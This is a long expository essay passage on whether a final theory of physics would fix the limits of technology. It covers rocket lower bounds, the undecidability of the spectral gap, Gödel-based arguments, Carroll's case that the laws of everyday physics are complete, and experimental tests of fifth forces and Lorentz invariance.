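To reach a low orbit, a rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen can produce exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second. The mass ratio must then be about 8.5, so fuel and oxygen make up 88 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch. That is difficult but plausible, and dropping empty tanks makes it easier. The physics Tsiolkovsky used was enough to show that chemical rockets could reach orbit, although he had none of the pumps, alloys or guidance systems that a real rocket needs, and the first satellite did not fly until 54 years later.

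Such a calculation gives a lower bound. If C is the true ceiling on some kind of performance, and one sound design reaches x, then C is at least x. Better designs and new laws can only raise this bound. Proving that C is at most some value y is much harder, because the proof has to cover every design and every law a design could exploit.

Rockets also illustrate the two ways an upper bound can fail, which are overlooking a possible design and not knowing the relevant physics. Suppose someone in 1903 had concluded that no rocket's exhaust could be much faster than that of the best chemical fuel. They would have overlooked engines that use electric fields to push out charged atoms at 30 kilometres per second or more. Engineers have since built such engines, using physics that was already known in 1903. The estimate would also have left out nuclear reactions, which release several million times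 more energy per kilogram than chemical fuels, because physicists didn't yet understand them.

A final theory would rule out only the mistake of missing a law. Physicists could then say "no machine can do this" without adding "unless we are missing a law", as long as they knew that their theory was final and not just the latest one. They would still have to rule out every design. This is easy when a limit follows directly from a general law such as conservation of energy, which applies to every machine. It is much harder for a question such as which material makes the best battery.

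Lower bounds also depend on an assumption, though a weaker one. Tsiolkovsky only needed the known laws to hold under the conditions inside a rocket. Any undiscovered heavy particles would affect chemistry far too little to stop a chemical rocket from working. Deutsch's laws would give a stronger guarantee, because if a true law of constructor theory classes a task as possible, no undiscovered law can make it impossible.

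### Knowing the rules of chess

The rules of chess are complete and fit on a page, but nobody has proved whether White can always win with perfect play. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions, and a computer that settled a billion billion every second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to finish. Checkers has only about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 a Canadian team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

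Complete laws of physics would not necessarily let engineers work out what can be built. This is close to what Anderson meant when he rejected the constructionist hypothesis, the idea that someone who knows the fundamental laws can reconstruct the universe from them. In 1986, for example, physicists discovered that certain ceramics become superconductors at much higher temperatures than any previously known material. They had known the basic equation for electrons in matter for sixty years, but nobody had used it to predict the discovery.

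Engineers can design excellent machines without knowing the best possible one, just as chess programs beat the best human players without having solved the game. But the engineers can't always tell how much further a design could be improved.

Chess is finite, so a big enough computer could in principle find perfect play. Some problems in physics are harder, because no algorithm solves every case, however long it runs.

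### The spectral gap

The best-known example concerns the spectral gap, which is the difference between the lowest energy a material can have and the next lowest:

Δ = E₁ − E₀.

A material is gapped if the energy gap Δ stays above some fixed positive value as the sample grows without limit. It is gapless if the energy levels above the lowest one merge into a continuous range. The gap strongly affects how a material behaves near absolute zero, and it closes at certain phase transitions.

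In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it has a spectral gap. Their materials are mathematical models in which identical quantum particles sit on a square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours, in the same way everywhere. A few finite tables of numbers describe all the interactions, so anyone who had the tables would know the model's complete laws.

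The proof builds on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Cubitt and colleagues turned this halting problem into a question about energy:

1. They designed interactions for which the lowest-energy state contains the whole history of a computation, with every step present at once and labelled by a clock.
2. They hid the input in the digits of one of the interaction strengths. The encoded computer first reads out these digits and then runs a program on them.
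3. They added an energy penalty that applies if the program stops. For a single computer, this penalty fades to nothing as the grid grows.
4. They therefore added a set of tiles that fit together only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of every size in a growing sequence, and each square runs its own copy of the program. If the program stops, the number of squares big enough to show it grows with the area of the grid, so the total penalty grows without limit.
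5. Finally, they linked this energy to a second, gapless system and added one extra state with zero energy. If the program stops, the growing penalty pushes everything except the extra state far up in energy and leaves a gap of at least 1. If the program never stops, the continuous range of levels remains at the bottom.

An algorithm that could always detect the gap would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A standard argument also shows that, for any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list, there are particular models for which the axioms can neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists.

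### What the theorem leaves open for real materials

The theorem applies only to grids of unlimited size, and every real sample is finite. The energies of a finite grid are solutions of a finite equation, which a computer could solve given enough time. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as the grid grows, since even a ten-by-ten grid of particles with two states each has about 10³⁰ combinations.

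The result still matters for people who study finite samples to learn about larger ones. One of these models can look gapless at every size a computer can handle, yet a gap suddenly appears once the grid is big enough for the program to stop. No general method can calculate that size. If it is larger than any sample anyone will ever make, engineers can ignore the gap, because their samples will behave like gapless ones.

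Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their models are highly artificial. The particles need an enormous number of internal states, and in 2015 nobody knew whether the result would still hold if the interactions changed slightly. Lucia and others later extended the theorem to one-dimensional chains, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, have shown that this version does not hold under such changes.

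In the chain, special marker particles divide the line into segments, and each segment runs a copy of the program. Each segment receives an energy bonus, which becomes extremely small as the segment gets longer. The construction depends on an exact cancellation that lets this bonus determine whether the chain has a gap. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia added a small energy ε to every marker. However small ε is, it outweighs the bonus in all segments beyond a certain length. Only programs that stop within that length can then affect the result, and a finite calculation can check for those. An algorithm can therefore solve the gap problem for the altered chains.

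Real materials always contain small imperfections, so this fragility is a good reason not to expect undecidable behaviour in a laboratory wire. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional theorem is equally fragile. Its tiling pattern is much more rigid, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia don't expect such a simple change to disrupt it.

Another doubt was whether the original theorem depended on what happens at a sample's edges. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, removed the edges by studying the energy needed to disturb an infinite system locally. Starting from the same one-dimensional chains, they proved that the problem remains undecidable. They also found an algorithm that, given enough time, produces guaranteed upper limits as close to the true gap as desired, but no algorithm can do the same for lower limits.

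Xu and colleagues applied their algorithm to a well-known model of a magnet whose atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons. They proved that any gap in this model is at most 0.94 times the strength of the magnetic interaction. Physicists have argued for years about whether the model has a gap at all, and that question remains open. An undecidability theorem rules out a single method that works for all models, but physicists can still settle the question for particular ones.

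Making space discrete would not remove the undecidability of the spectral gap. The physicist Claus Kiefer told Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, that the gap is undecidable because the calculation treats space and time as continuous, and that a final theory should avoid this by making them discrete. But Cubitt and colleagues already used a grid of separate points, with finitely many states at each. The undecidability comes from letting the grid grow forever.

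### Gödel's theorem and the final theory

Some physicists go further and argue that mathematical logic rules out a final theory. They rely on the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could check (Feferman 2006, *The nature and significance of Gödel’s incompleteness theorems*). If such a system is consistent and includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers, some true statement about whole numbers cannot be proved in it.

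Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence D equivalent to "D has no proof in this system". If D had a proof, the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove D, and so D is true.

Stöltzner's *Gödel and the Theory of Everything* describes Weinberg's final theory as close to a complete formal system containing all physical laws, which makes it look like an obvious target for an argument from Gödel's theorem. In a 2004 book review for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that the theorem applies to the laws of physics because they are a finite set of rules and include the rules for doing mathematics. He concluded that physics is inexhaustible.

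Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that July. He agreed that a formal system containing both physics and arithmetic would leave some statements undecided. But Gödel's theorem guarantees undecided statements only about whole numbers, and the specifically physical laws "could conceivably be complete as such". He added that the mathematics physicists use fits within standard set theory, and probably within much weaker systems. Dyson thanked him and agreed that the case for endless science could be made without Gödel's theorem.

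Other logicians and computer scientists responded on a mailing list. In *Re: Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, the logician Davis (2004) pointed out that the paths of three bodies attracting one another are notoriously hard to work out, yet nobody concludes that Newton's theory of gravity is missing a law. In *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, the computer scientist McCarthy (2004) used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Patterns of cells can act as computers, so the grid could in principle contain physicists. They might correctly guess the rules of their world and have no more fundamental physics to find, although their mathematics would be as inexhaustible as ours.

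The spectral gap theorem, which came eleven years later, slightly weakens Feferman's reply. It shows that some statements about energy levels are undecidable, and these look much more like physics than Gödel's sentence D does. But Davis's point still holds, because the interactions in the theorem's models are completely known and only a consequence of them is undecidable.

In his lecture *Gödel and the End of Physics*, Stephen Hawking (2002) first considered a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which concerns whether every even number of wooden blocks can be split into two prime-numbered piles. He set this aside because anyone can check a particular number of blocks in a finite number of steps. He was more interested in the fact that physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does, and Hawking thought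 we might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete.

He connected this with gravity. Storing a model of the universe takes particles, and those particles have energy. If people pack too much information into one region, the region collapses into a black hole. The most information a region can hold is proportional to the area of its boundary, so no model can record what is happening at every point of space. Hawking had once expected an ultimate theory, but he said he had changed his mind and was glad the search would never end.

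The argument from black holes gives good reason to think nobody inside the universe can store a complete description of its state. But laws can be short even when the state they govern is enormous, as in the Game of Life. Hawking offered the link between self-reference and incomplete laws only as an analogy. Feferman concluded that Gödel's theorem is "neither here nor there" for the fundamental laws of physics.

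Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious recent version of this argument in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a formal system and combine Gödel's theorem with two related results. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin proved that it cannot settle statements above a certain level of complexity. They conclude that no wholly algorithmic theory of everything is possible, and propose adding a "truth predicate", a non-algorithmic rule that would pick out true but unprovable statements. They also infer that the universe can't be a computer simulation.

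Much of this depends on the claim that Gödel's unprovable sentences correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes. Faizal and colleagues assert this but do not derive it. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short comment from outside professional physics, objects that they confuse proving statements about a system with running it. A computer can run the Game of Life step by step forever, although no algorithm can predict the fate of every pattern. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if computing nature's next step required solving an undecidable problem, and nobody has found a physical process for which it does.

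The extra rule wouldn't help engineers either. By design, no algorithm can list the truths it picks out, and Faizal and colleagues give no practical way to consult it.

### Missing laws and missing answers

The Gödel arguments conflate two kinds of ignorance that have different remedies. Physicists may lack a law, or they may have the laws and be unable to work out a consequence.

| What is missing | Example | What could supply it |
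|---|---|---|
| A law | The nature of dark matter | Observations under new conditions, and a theory to explain them |
| The result of a finite but very long calculation | Perfect play in chess | Faster computers, mathematical shortcuts or luck |
| A general method | Whether any given infinite grid has a gap | Nothing for all cases, but separate proofs for some |

Engineers who can't calculate how a device will behave can often build and test it instead, as physicists did with the ceramic superconductors. A single working device establishes a lower bound on what can be built, even if nobody can explain why it works.

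Experiments can't prove an upper bound in the same way. A search through larger and larger arrangements of atoms for one that does a certain job will eventually succeed if such an arrangement exists. Otherwise the search will never end, and there may be no general method for finding out that it is hopeless. Complete laws could therefore leave some upper bounds without a proof.

Limiting the size of the machine removes this difficulty in principle. If Hawking's limit on information is right, a region of a given size has only finitely many distinguishable states, so only finitely many designs fit inside it. If the laws are also computable, someone with unlimited computing power could check how each design would perform over, say, a hundred years. Complete laws would then settle whether any machine of that size could do the job, but there would be far more designs than chess positions, too many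 for anyone to check in practice.

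## Are the laws governing ordinary matter already complete?

Physicists may already know every law that matters for ordinary objects, even though they are far from a final theory. The American physicist Sean Carroll first defended this view in a magazine article, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), and set it out most fully in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). He means the laws of the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll expects physicists to find more particles and forces, and perhaps a deeper theory unlike any they have now, but he argues that these discoveries will not change the account of things people meet in everyday life.

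His argument has six steps:

1. At low energies, nature behaves like an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of this kind, and it agrees with every experiment under everyday conditions.
3. It could be incomplete in two ways. The known fields might behave differently from what it predicts, or there might be other fields.
4. Experiments and the structure of effective theories leave almost no room for different behaviour.
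5. Particles of any other field must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to affect everyday life.
6. Physicists therefore have good reason to think they know all the laws behind everyday life.

### Energies people meet

For the first step, Carroll relies on a result that Weinberg called a "folk theorem", because nobody has proved it rigorously. If quantum mechanics and relativity hold, distant experiments don't affect one another, and nature contains particles at low energies, then any deeper theory should look like a quantum field theory at low energies. This should be true whether the deeper theory describes strings, separate points of space or something else. The reasoning doesn't cover very strong fields, such as those near black holes.

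An effective field theory also has a cutoff, so physicists know roughly where to stop trusting it. Newton's laws have no such cutoff, so only experiments could show where they fail. This difference is Carroll's best answer to an objection in Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), that leading thinkers in many periods, including the ancient Greeks, would have said they understood everyday physics. The answer depends on the folk theorem's assumptions, since a cutoff doesn't indicate whether quantum mechanics itself might fail.

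Carroll compares the cutoff with the energy per particle in everyday events. A speeding bullet has a lot of energy in total, but each of its protons has only about 0.01 eV. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV. Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV, and nuclear reactions in the Sun involve 10⁸ eV at most. Carroll adds a margin and sets the limit at 10⁹ eV. Muons from cosmic rays, which constantly pass through everyone, average about 4 × 10⁹ eV at ground level, so a few natural collisions slightly exceed his limit.

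Experimenters have tested the Core Theory thoroughly up to about 10¹¹ eV. Carroll uses this figure instead of the Large Hadron Collider's 10¹³ eV because each quark or gluon carries only part of its proton's energy. The energies of everyday events stay about a hundred times below 10¹¹ eV.

### Could the known fields behave differently?

Physicists had little freedom in writing down the Standard Model. According to *Quantum field theories with many fields* (Fraser-Taliente, 2025), its form follows from the list of known particles, a few basic principles such as relativity, and the fact that any deeper theory appears only at much higher energies. These constraints leave about 27 numbers that experimenters have to measure.

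The theory also allows infinitely many further terms. If the cutoff is 10¹¹ eV, their estimated effect is about one part in 10²⁰ for chemistry, three parts in 100 million for deuterium-tritium fusion, and one part in 10,000 for a process at 10⁹ eV.

These estimates assume that the dimensionless coefficient of each term is roughly 1. Physicists have reason to be wary of this assumption, because the Higgs mass and the energy of empty space are both far smaller than similar reasoning suggests. But physicists can measure both of those quantities directly. A hidden term would need a coefficient of about 10¹⁴ to change chemistry by even one part in a million. It would then overwhelm the known forces in collisions near 10¹¹ eV, and experimenters could hardly have missed that.

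### Crossing symmetry

The other possibility is an undiscovered particle, which Carroll calls X. To matter in everyday life, X would have to interact with ordinary matter much more strongly than neutrinos do. Tens of billions of neutrinos from the Sun pass through every square centimetre of a person each second, with no noticeable effect. X also can't have an ordinary electric charge or interact through the strong force, because physicists would have detected such a particle long ago.

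If X affects ordinary matter, it must exchange something with electrons or quarks. Suppose an electron and an X scatter off each other by exchanging a particle Y. Crossing symmetry is the rule that the formula for a process still holds if an incoming particle is replaced by an outgoing antiparticle, or the reverse. Applied to this example, it turns scattering into a process in which an electron and a positron annihilate into a Y, which then becomes an X and an anti-X. In the simplest case, the formula for the strength of both processes is

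A ≈ g_e g_X / (q² − M²),

where g_e and g_X measure how strongly Y interacts with electrons and with X, M is the mass of Y in energy units, and q² is the square of the energy Y carries minus the square of its momentum. In scattering q² is negative, and in annihilation it is positive. If X scatters off electrons at all, neither g_e nor g_X is zero, so electron-positron collisions with enough energy will sometimes produce X.

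*Physics of the Analytic S-Matrix* (2023) gives the familiar example that the formula for a photon bouncing off an electron also describes an electron and a positron annihilating into two photons.

Carroll's claim that crossing symmetry guarantees that such searches can work is slightly too strong. Murray Gell-Mann, Marvin Goldberger and Walter Thirring introduced the idea in 1954, but *Crossing symmetry including non planar diagrams in perturbative QFT* (2025) still describes a general proof as an open problem. *Bounds on Crossing Symmetry* (2021) credits Jacques Bros, Henri Epstein and Vladimir Glaser with proofs for two particles turning into two or three, in theories without massless particles. Electrons interact with massless photons, and *Crossing Symmetry in the Planar Limit* (2021) lists processes involving massless particles among the unproven cases. This is a small weakness, because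 physicists can see the symmetry directly in the formula for a simple exchange like the one above.

### Counting invisible particles

The best-known search of this kind used the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP), which ran at CERN from 1989 to 2000. It produced millions of Z bosons, which sometimes decay into neutrinos that escape unseen. Every additional kind of particle that a Z can decay into shortens its lifetime, which spreads its mass over a wider range and lowers the peak rate of visible decays. From these effects, physicists calculated that 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino would account for all the invisible decays.

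The Standard Model has three kinds of neutrino. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV, roughly half the mass of the Z boson, interacts with known matter as strongly as neutrinos do.

The LEP figure was two standard deviations below three, and physicists have since found out why. The experimenters had measured the number of collisions by counting electrons and positrons that glanced off one another at small angles. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) explains that the oncoming bunch of particles pulled these electrons and positrons inwards. Some missed the detectors, so the experimenters underestimated the number of collisions by almost 0.1 per cent. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, recalculated how often such glancing collisions should happen. With both corrections, the LEP figure is 2.9963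 ± 0.0074, which agrees well with three.

The new count leaves slightly more room for an undiscovered particle than the old one did. Within two standard deviations, the Z could now decay into such a particle up to about 1 per cent as often as into one kind of neutrino. A particle produced at that rate would interact with the Z about a tenth as strongly as a neutrino does.

LEP was less sensitive to particles that interact through a very light Y. When X scatters slowly, q² is close to zero and the strength of the scattering depends on g_e g_X/M². If Y were 10,000 times lighter than the Z, slow scattering would be just as strong with both couplings 10,000 times weaker, but LEP would then have made almost no X particles. Carroll replies that a light Y would itself have added to the LEP count, but this is true only if Y interacts about as strongly as a neutrino. Experiments that fire electrons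 into thick targets and check for missing energy have excluded many possible light carriers, but not all.

If X is heavier than about 10¹¹ eV, accelerators may not be able to produce it, so Carroll uses a limit on its abundance instead. Astronomers know roughly how much dark matter there is near the Sun, and X can't add up to more than that. A particle of mass m can therefore number at most about

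3 × 10¹¹ eV / m

per litre. For a mass of 10¹¹ eV, this is three particles per litre, compared with more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air.

The limit assumes that the particles are spread out evenly. Particles that stick to ordinary matter could have built up in the oceans, but physicists have searched seawater for abnormally heavy atoms and found none.

### A fifth force

A particle could also be too weakly interacting to detect by itself and still produce a noticeable force when huge numbers of atoms act together, as gravity does. Physicists usually describe such a fifth force as an addition to the gravitational energy of two masses:

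V = −(G m₁ m₂ / r) × (1 + α e^(−r/λ)).

Here α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ is its range. The range is ħ/mc, where m is the mass of the particle that carries the force, so a lighter particle gives a longer range. A mass of 0.002 eV gives a range of about a tenth of a millimetre.

Lee and Adelberger (2020) looked for such a force in *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*. They hung a thin platinum disc from a long wire and rotated another disc close to it. Both discs had patterns of holes that repeated 18 and 120 times around the circle, so gravity twisted the hanging disc 18 and 120 times per turn. A metal membrane a hundredth of a millimetre thick blocked electric forces. They varied the gap from 3 millimetres down to 0.052 millimetres and found no departure from Newton's law.

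Carroll used data collected in 2009, and some of the limits have since become much tighter. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) compares the best results at each distance.

| Range of the force | Most sensitive experiments | Greatest possible strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | Torsion balances (objects hanging from a twisting wire) | Less than 10⁻⁴ of gravity |
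| 0.1 millimetres | Torsion balances | Weaker than gravity |
| 1 micrometre | Torsion balances and tests of the Casimir force, a quantum attraction between nearby surfaces | About 10⁹ times gravity in the 2009 data, or 10⁻²⁷ of electromagnetism |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the size of an atom | Scattering of slow neutrons | About 10⁻⁶ of electromagnetism in the 2009 data |

The limits on new forces weaken at short range because small objects pull on each other very weakly and stray electric forces are hard to block. According to *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation* (2024), nobody has directly measured gravity between surfaces less than 52 micrometres apart. A fifth force much stronger than gravity could exist at such distances. Carroll replies that electric forces at that range are so much stronger that the new force would still make no practical difference.

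These experiments also test whether quantum gravity might be easier to reach than expected. In some theories, the curled-up extra dimensions are far larger than the Planck length. With two such dimensions, gravity would follow 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r² at distances smaller than their size. It would grow so quickly at short range that its quantum effects could become strong near 10¹³ eV instead of 10²⁸ eV. Murata and colleagues report that Large Hadron Collider results put this lowered Planck scale above 1.1 × 10¹³ eV, which limits the two dimensions to about 4 micrometres. The best torsion balance limits them to 11 micrometres. If such dimensions are only slightly smaller than these limits, a somewhat larger collider could study quantum gravity.

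### Pions, muons and neutrinos

Carroll therefore expects new technology to keep relying on particles and forces that physicists already know. The last discovery of a new particle, force or quantum-field behaviour that anyone put to use, he writes, was "arguably the discovery of the pion in 1947". Engineers have since found cleverer ways to use what was already known, and he counts quantum computers among these. He argues that any particles still to be found either need an accelerator costing billions and vanish almost at once, or interact too weakly to handle.

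The practical uses of muons don't contradict his claim, because physicists discovered the muon in 1936, eleven years before the pion. Physicists have found a large hidden space in the Great Pyramid and mapped the wrecked reactors at Fukushima by measuring how many cosmic-ray muons pass through them.

Neutrinos are a harder case because nobody detected one until 1956. Detectors near a nuclear reactor can use its neutrinos to show whether it is running, which could help inspectors, and in 2012 physicists at Fermilab used neutrinos to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock. So far these uses have been demonstrated but are not established technologies. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930, so the answer depends partly on whether its discovery dates from his proposal or from its detection.

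A better counterexample is the discovery in 1957 that the weak force treats left and right differently. Because of this asymmetry, muons from decaying pions have aligned spins, and the positrons they emit when they decay tend to fly out along the spin. Researchers now routinely put muons into magnets, superconductors and battery materials and use the positrons to measure the magnetic fields inside. The asymmetry was new behaviour of a quantum field, so it meets Carroll's definition. But it moves his date by only ten years, and muon beams are still a tool for specialists.

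The long gap since then is good evidence that new particles have become harder to use, but not that they are useless in principle. The cost of an accelerator, for example, depends on economics and engineering as well as on the laws of nature.

### Loopholes Carroll accepts

Carroll names three ways his claim could fail, all of which go beyond effective field theory.

A force might depend on how particles are arranged, as well as on how many there are. In a local theory, the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its parts. Without that rule, the same electrons, protons and neutrons might produce a force when they form a brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. As far as Carroll knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and he sees little reason to. If such an effect existed, engineers could exploit it, but it hasn't appeared in the many intricate devices they have already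 built.

Quantum measurements might not be as random as they seem. Quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each result, and Carroll allows that nature might subtly favour particular results. Penrose and the philosopher David Chalmers have explored related ideas in connection with consciousness.

Something non-physical might also influence matter. Carroll assumes throughout that it doesn't, and admits that "all bets are off" if it does. Anyone who thinks it does still has to explain how it changes the motion of particles whose behaviour physicists have measured very precisely.

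### Does the large always depend on the small?

Carroll assumes that what happens to large objects depends on what their smallest parts do. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024), the philosopher Emily Adlam questions whether this holds at every scale. Adlam begins with the equations physicists use to calculate how the strengths of forces change with distance. These equations usually work in both directions. If physicists measure the strong force at one distance, they can predict its strength at shorter and longer distances, and experiments have confirmed such predictions.

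Moving to larger scales means averaging over fine detail. Adlam argues that this loses information about what the particles are doing at a particular moment, but usually not about the laws they follow. She concludes that the mathematics doesn't force anyone to treat the small-scale laws as more basic. In practice, physicists can't work out all the small-scale laws from a large-scale theory, because a heavy particle may have no visible effect on it.

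Treating the larger scale as basic might help with some old puzzles. For instance, the energy of empty space seems to require two large numbers to cancel almost perfectly. If the small measured value is basic, they have to cancel, and the coincidence needs no further explanation. Adlam also discusses an interpretation of quantum mechanics by Adrian Kent, in which most events at the smallest scales happen only when something such as a detector magnifies them.

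Adlam presents all this as a possibility worth studying, and accepts that new physics at short distances could solve the same puzzles. Her doubts concern distances much smaller than an atom, so they do little to weaken Carroll's conclusion. Chemists can rely on the measured behaviour of electrons and nuclei whichever scale is more basic. Her idea is a bigger challenge to Weinberg's expectation that the deepest laws govern very small things.

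### Conditions that nobody meets

The main gap in Carroll's argument, as a guide to the limits of technology, is that it covers only the conditions people normally encounter, and engineers often create others. Free neutrons, for example, are rare in nature and last only about 15 minutes, but nuclear reactors produce enough of them to power cities. Hospitals make positrons every day for medical scans.

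This matters most for the limit on abundance, because the figure of at most three particles of 10¹¹ eV per litre covers only those that occur naturally. If a heavy particle were stable and interacted strongly with matter, people might produce it in an accelerator, store it and use it in machines that otherwise run at ordinary energies, perhaps to speed up nuclear fusion. Searches at the Large Hadron Collider have found no long-lived charged particles with masses up to roughly 10¹² eV, but they don't cover much heavier ones.

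Carroll's argument also doesn't apply to machines that work far above his cutoff of 10¹¹ eV. Cosmic rays occasionally reach energies that no collider can. The most energetic arrive with about 3 × 10²⁰ eV, and when one hits a proton in the air, the effective collision energy is about fifty times the Large Hadron Collider's. Carroll classes such events as astrophysics, and they are far too rare to study the way physicists study collisions in an accelerator.

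His argument also doesn't cover very strong gravity. The usual measure of gravity's strength, GM/rc², is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the Earth's surface and about 0.2 at the surface of a neutron star. General relativity has passed the tests astronomers have made near black holes, but nobody knows what happens deep inside them.

Carroll's case is therefore strong for materials, medicines, computers and ordinary nuclear reactors, as long as they contain only the known particles. A final theory would probably not change the limits on those technologies. The argument does not extend to machines that use much higher energies, strong gravity or manufactured particles.

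### Known laws, unknown behaviour

Ordinary matter can surprise physicists even where the laws are complete, as the high-temperature superconductors of 1986 did. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first of these ceramics, which worked at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, well above the previous record of 23. Within a year, other researchers had found one that worked at 93 degrees, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. Theorists then argued for decades about what makes the electrons in these materials pair up.

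The answer is very unlikely to involve a new law. Breaking up a pair of electrons takes only a few hundredths of an electronvolt, more than a trillion times less than the energies at which physicists have tested the Core Theory. The difficulty is solving the known equations for so many electrons at once.

A material that superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure would transform power grids and make powerful magnets much cheaper, and it might require no physics beyond the Core Theory. Known laws already determine the highest temperature at which any arrangement of ordinary atoms can superconduct, but nobody has been able to calculate it.

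## Could new physics lift the limits on speed, reach and computation?

Unlike the limit on superconductors, some limits follow directly from a few general principles, and new physics could lift them only by breaking one of those principles. The limit on speed comes from relativity. The limit on how many galaxies anyone could reach also depends on dark energy. The best-known limits on quantum computers come from quantum mechanics, chiefly from the linearity of its equations.

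### Messages to the past

Relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages to their own past, though it doesn't strictly forbid such signals. This follows from Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. As a result of this principle, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time.

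Suppose a ship leaves Earth at 0.8 times the speed of light. Earth and the ship both have transmitters whose signals arrive instantly, as judged by the sender. At this speed, each side judges the other's clock to run at 0.6 times the normal rate.

1. Ten years after launch, Earth sends a message. By Earth's reckoning the ship's clock then reads 6 years, so the crew receives the message at that moment.
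2. The crew replies at once. By their reckoning Earth's clock is the slow one, and it reads 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 years.
3. The reply reaches Earth 3.6 years after launch, which is 6.4 years before Earth sent the first message.

If a signal travels at any speed u greater than the speed of light c, even a finite one, it arrives before it leaves according to an observer moving in the same direction faster than c²/u.

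Faster-than-light signalling therefore requires either that people can send messages to the past, with the contradictions that seem to follow, or that Lorentz invariance fails. For example, signals might outrun light only relative to one special state of motion. The ship's transmitter would then work differently from Earth's, and the reply would always arrive after the original message was sent.

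### Testing Lorentz invariance

In some theories of quantum gravity, Lorentz invariance fails slightly, and a photon's speed depends on its energy E:

v ≈ c(1 ± E/E₁),

where E₁ is an unknown energy, perhaps near the Planck scale. The effect would be tiny, but it could build up over a long journey.

In October 2022, the LHAASO observatory in Sichuan recorded more than 64,000 photons from the brightest gamma-ray burst ever seen. The photons had energies of 2 × 10¹¹ to 7 × 10¹² eV and had travelled for about two billion years. If E₁ were the Planck energy, photons of 10¹² eV would have arrived about six seconds earlier or later than those of much lower energy. The team sorted the photons into ten groups by energy and compared how each group brightened and faded. They found no significant lag, and *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (2024)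 puts E₁ above ten times the Planck energy. The speed might instead change with the square of the energy, as (E/E₂)². That effect would be much smaller, so the test only limits E₂ to above 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the Planck energy.

A newer test looks for photons that should not have survived their journey. If high-energy photons moved slightly faster than c, they would behave as though they had mass, and they could decay into an electron and a positron. In the squared case, the square of this effective mass is E⁴/E₂², in energy units. Decay becomes possible once that exceeds (2m)², where m is the electron's mass. Every photon of energy E that reaches Earth is therefore evidence that

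E₂ > E²/2m.

*Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2026) used this argument and a similar one about photons splitting into three. Cygnus X-3 is a binary system about 29,000 light-years away, and LHAASO has detected photons from it with energies up to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ eV. The team ruled out a sudden cutoff below 3.05 × 10¹⁵ eV. The splitting argument then puts E₂ above 1.7 × 10²⁶ eV, about 1 per cent of the Planck energy and nearly ten times better than earlier limits. For the linear case, the decay argument puts E₁ above two million times the Planck energy. The result depends heavily on the only two photons above 2.5 × 10¹⁵ eV, but the team expected almost no false signals at such energies.

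Physicists have been less able to rule out photons that slow down at high energy. *Is There New Physics Beyond 30 TeV in the BOAT?* (2025) cites limits on E₂ of only about 10⁻⁷ of the Planck energy for that case. *Constraining Lorentz invariance violation from the depth of air-shower maximum* (Martynenko, Rubtsov and colleagues, 2026) describes Lorentz violation as strongly constrained but not excluded. Slower high-energy photons would not help anyone travel faster than other light, though.

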